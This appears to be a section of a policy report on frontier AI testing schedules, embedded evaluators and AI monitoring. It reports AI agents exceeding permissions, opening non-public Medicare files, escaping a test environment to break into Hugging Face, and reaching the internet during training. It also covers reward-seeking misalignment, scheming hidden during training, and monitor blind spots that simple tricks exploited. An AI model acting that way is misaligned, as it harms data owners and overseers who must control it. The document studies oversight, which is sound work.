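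The earlier formulas show how large a margin this requires. If a capability doubles every *d* months and the next test is *T* months away, it can grow by a factor of 2^(*T*/*d*) before that test. With a doubling time of four months, that is a factor of about 1.7 over three months and 2.8 over six. If a model became dangerous once it could handle eight-hour tasks, the developer would have to set the alert threshold at about 4.8 hours with quarterly tests or about 2.8 hours with half-yearly tests. The threshold would have to be lower still if the test sometimes misses the capability or the developer needs time to build safeguards.

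| Test | Trigger | Longest interval | Depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, scalable evaluations | Release of a covered model | None set | Automated, with strong elicitation |
| OpenAI, deep dives | Decision of the Safety Advisory Group | None set | Experts, laboratory studies or outside evaluators |
| EU Code, lighter-touch | Points the company chooses | Set by the company | Can be automated and omit most requirements |
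| EU Code, full assessment | New model, major change or serious incident | Six months for the most capable models, with exceptions | Strong elicitation, about 20 business days, usually outsiders |
| Anthropic, comprehensive assessment (2024) | Fourfold effective compute | Six months of improvements | In-depth tests for each threat |
| Google DeepMind, early-warning evaluations (2024) | Sixfold effective compute | Three months of fine-tuning | Alert set below the dangerous level |

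### Auditors and embedded evaluators

Developers mostly decide for themselves when to involve outsiders. Charnock and colleagues quote the current policies of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, which provide for external evaluations "as appropriate", while OpenAI promises them "when available and feasible".

Starting in 2028, Illinois's SB 315 will require large developers to hire a third party for an independent audit every year. The auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's requirements for safety frameworks, such as publishing one that describes how it uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks. A developer whose tests tend to miss problems could probably still pass if it had described the tests properly and run them as promised. California's SB 53 instead requires developers to report the results of risk assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule,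 they must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models.

In September 2026, Charnock and colleagues proposed that independent evaluators work in a developer's offices with much the same access as its employees. The evaluators could test the live systems, question staff and read internal records. They would first examine how the developer monitors its own AI agents, how it restricts what those agents can do, and whether its models behave as intended.

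Charnock and colleagues want this review to be continuous because developers keep changing their internal agents' models, tools, tasks and monitoring. A report on those systems soon goes out of date. Evaluators who stay can look into a change when it happens and check months later whether a repair still works. They also don't have to renegotiate access and relearn the systems for each visit.

The first two embedded reviews, both in 2026, were much shorter. One METR employee spent three weeks at Anthropic and covered only part of its monitoring. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, planned two days at OpenAI to investigate the Hugging Face incident and stayed for six. They couldn't question the model involved. They had roughly 1,300 transcripts and 1.2 million message-board entries to analyse, and left much of the reading to AI agents that were often unreliable. The AI-assisted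 analysis cost about $400,000.

Charnock and colleagues admit that continuous review would have several costs:

- Evaluators would see trade secrets, sometimes by accident.
- Their findings could damage the developer's reputation or become evidence in court.
- Developers would have to provide staff, supervision and secure equipment throughout.
- Few organisations are qualified to do this work, so embedded reviews could take people away from evaluating models before release.

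They also accept that periodic visits may be enough where systems change slowly, but expect this to be uncommon. They think continuous review is probably already justified, with detailed public reports at least every quarter and extra investigations after serious incidents. Until continuous review is feasible, they would accept periodic visits that last as long as the work requires.

Outside AI, US regulators have set a precedent by keeping at least two resident inspectors at each nuclear power plant and a permanent team at the largest banks. A permanent team can look for faults at almost any time, but it can't examine everything at once, so its chance of finding a particular fault in a given week may still be low.

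Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged in September to give embedded evaluators ongoing access. They would get desks, company laptops and permissions like those of Anthropic's internal risk teams. Under his proposal, the developer could remove sensitive information from a report, but not a finding just because it was unfavourable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised independent evaluators employee-like access. Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft expressed general support. These promises are voluntary, and promising access leaves open how long evaluators may stay and what they may publish.

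### What the tests caught in 2026

Tests before release led OpenAI to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. According to The Wall Street Journal, the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) presents the decision as an example of holding back a model that needs more time to meet the company's safety standards. OpenAI found this fault before the public was exposed to it. But an agent that exceeds its permissions can also do harm inside the company, so a test just before public release can come too late to prevent that harm.

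With the original Astra, a quick warning led to a slower, more thorough assessment. After OpenAI announced on 7 August that it could not rule out critical cyber capabilities, it gathered more evidence, ran further evaluations and confirmed the rating 25 days later in *Path to Astra*. OpenAI acted before that confirmation. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, cites the preliminary evidence as one reason for strengthening monitoring and containment throughout training.

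OpenAI was much slower to notice that one of its agents had opened non-public files belonging to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme mainly for older people. The agent opened the files in June, and the company learned of this in August, between one and three months later depending on the exact dates. A test before release might have shown that the agent tended to exceed its permissions, but someone had to examine records of its actual work to learn that it had opened particular files.

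OpenAI has since expanded its monitoring, which now works much like the escalation programme described earlier. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, small classifiers first check a model's internal activity for suspicious patterns. Other models then examine its reasoning and tool use, after which AI agents can read the full transcript and decide whether a person needs to intervene. Constantin puts the computing overhead of the new monitoring at about 20%.

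During a training run in September, a model reached the live internet by exploiting an error in the system that looks up internet addresses. Monitoring flagged this within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later, while the run was still under way.

OpenAI also replayed its records of the Hugging Face incident through the new system. The system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped from their test environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. The replay is weaker evidence than the September case, because OpenAI strengthened the system after the incident and knew what the system needed to catch.

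Continuous monitoring can have blind spots. During three weeks at Anthropic, METR found that a bug had left agents unmonitored if other agents had started them. It also found that simple tricks for fooling the monitor were extremely effective. Running the monitoring for longer could not have revealed these faults, so people had to test the monitoring itself in depth.

These cases don't show which kind of test works best. A monitor that detects an internet connection within 15 minutes may never detect that an agent has read the wrong file. Most of the accounts also come from the companies, which can choose what to publish.

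Nobody can count the faults that no test has found. Suppose faults appear evenly over a year, each has the same chance of discovery every day, and a fault takes six months to find on average. By the end of the year, testers would have found about 57% of the faults, after just under three months on average. The testing would look about twice as fast as it was, because the records would omit the faults that take longest to find.

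### How sensitive are the cheap tests?

Outsiders need to know how many faults a developer's frequent tests miss to judge whether the developer can rely on them. Neither OpenAI's framework nor the EU Code gives a measured sensitivity, which is the share of faults a test catches. OpenAI says it invests in evaluations with "high precision and high recall" but gives no figures for either. Recall is another word for sensitivity, and precision is the share of flags that are correct.

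Companies that sign the Code must allow a safety margin for weak elicitation and other errors, and may consider the accuracy of similar past assessments. They may also use models with planted faults. The AI Office receives their detailed results, while the public gets at most a summary.

Before training a model, Anthropic reviews the training tasks for any that might reward the model for seeking power. According to Charnock and colleagues, Anthropic acknowledges that it hasn't measured how well this review works and that some problematic tasks got through.

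Automated evaluations have also missed at least one seriously misaligned model. Charnock and colleagues describe Hacker-Opus, an Anthropic model that strongly tended to pursue rewards. Anthropic's automated alignment evaluations did not detect severe misalignment in it, even though it readily took part in a simulated version of the Hugging Face attack. One model is too few to estimate how often such evaluations miss severe misalignment.

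Defenders of automation point to the pace of releases. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* gives this reason for adding automated tests to the company's deep dives. Johannes Heidecke, then the company's head of preparedness, said automation had helped OpenAI strike "a good balance", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*.

A better argument for frequent tests is that a simple test during training may detect scheming that a thorough evaluation of the finished model would miss. Charnock and colleagues cite work by Apollo Research suggesting that a model's tendency to scheme can grow during training and then become hidden, as the model stops writing down its reasoning or learns to phrase it innocently. Tests on intermediate versions can run alongside training, so they need not delay a release.

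*OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of version 2, argues that capability tests show only the minimum a model can do, while safety decisions depend on the maximum. It recommends that OpenAI add a safety buffer to its test results to account for capabilities that better elicitation might reveal. With this buffer, OpenAI would not have to rush to finish every evaluation before a release.

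The critic also argues that observing a model's behaviour gives little evidence about scheming, because a scheming model could take catastrophic actions so rarely that none would occur during testing. This objection also applies to deep dives if the experts examine only the model's behaviour. The critic complains, too, that OpenAI ignored an earlier commitment to have independent auditors check its results, and that version 2 provides for outside evaluation only if OpenAI considers it warranted.

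OpenAI has since addressed part of the criticism. Its 2026 governance framework promises "appropriate safety margins" and says that the company has sometimes treated a model as dangerous because it couldn't rule the danger out. But its explanation of how it decides whether a risk is acceptable doesn't give the size of those margins, so outsiders can't tell whether they are large enough to make up for what the automated tests miss.
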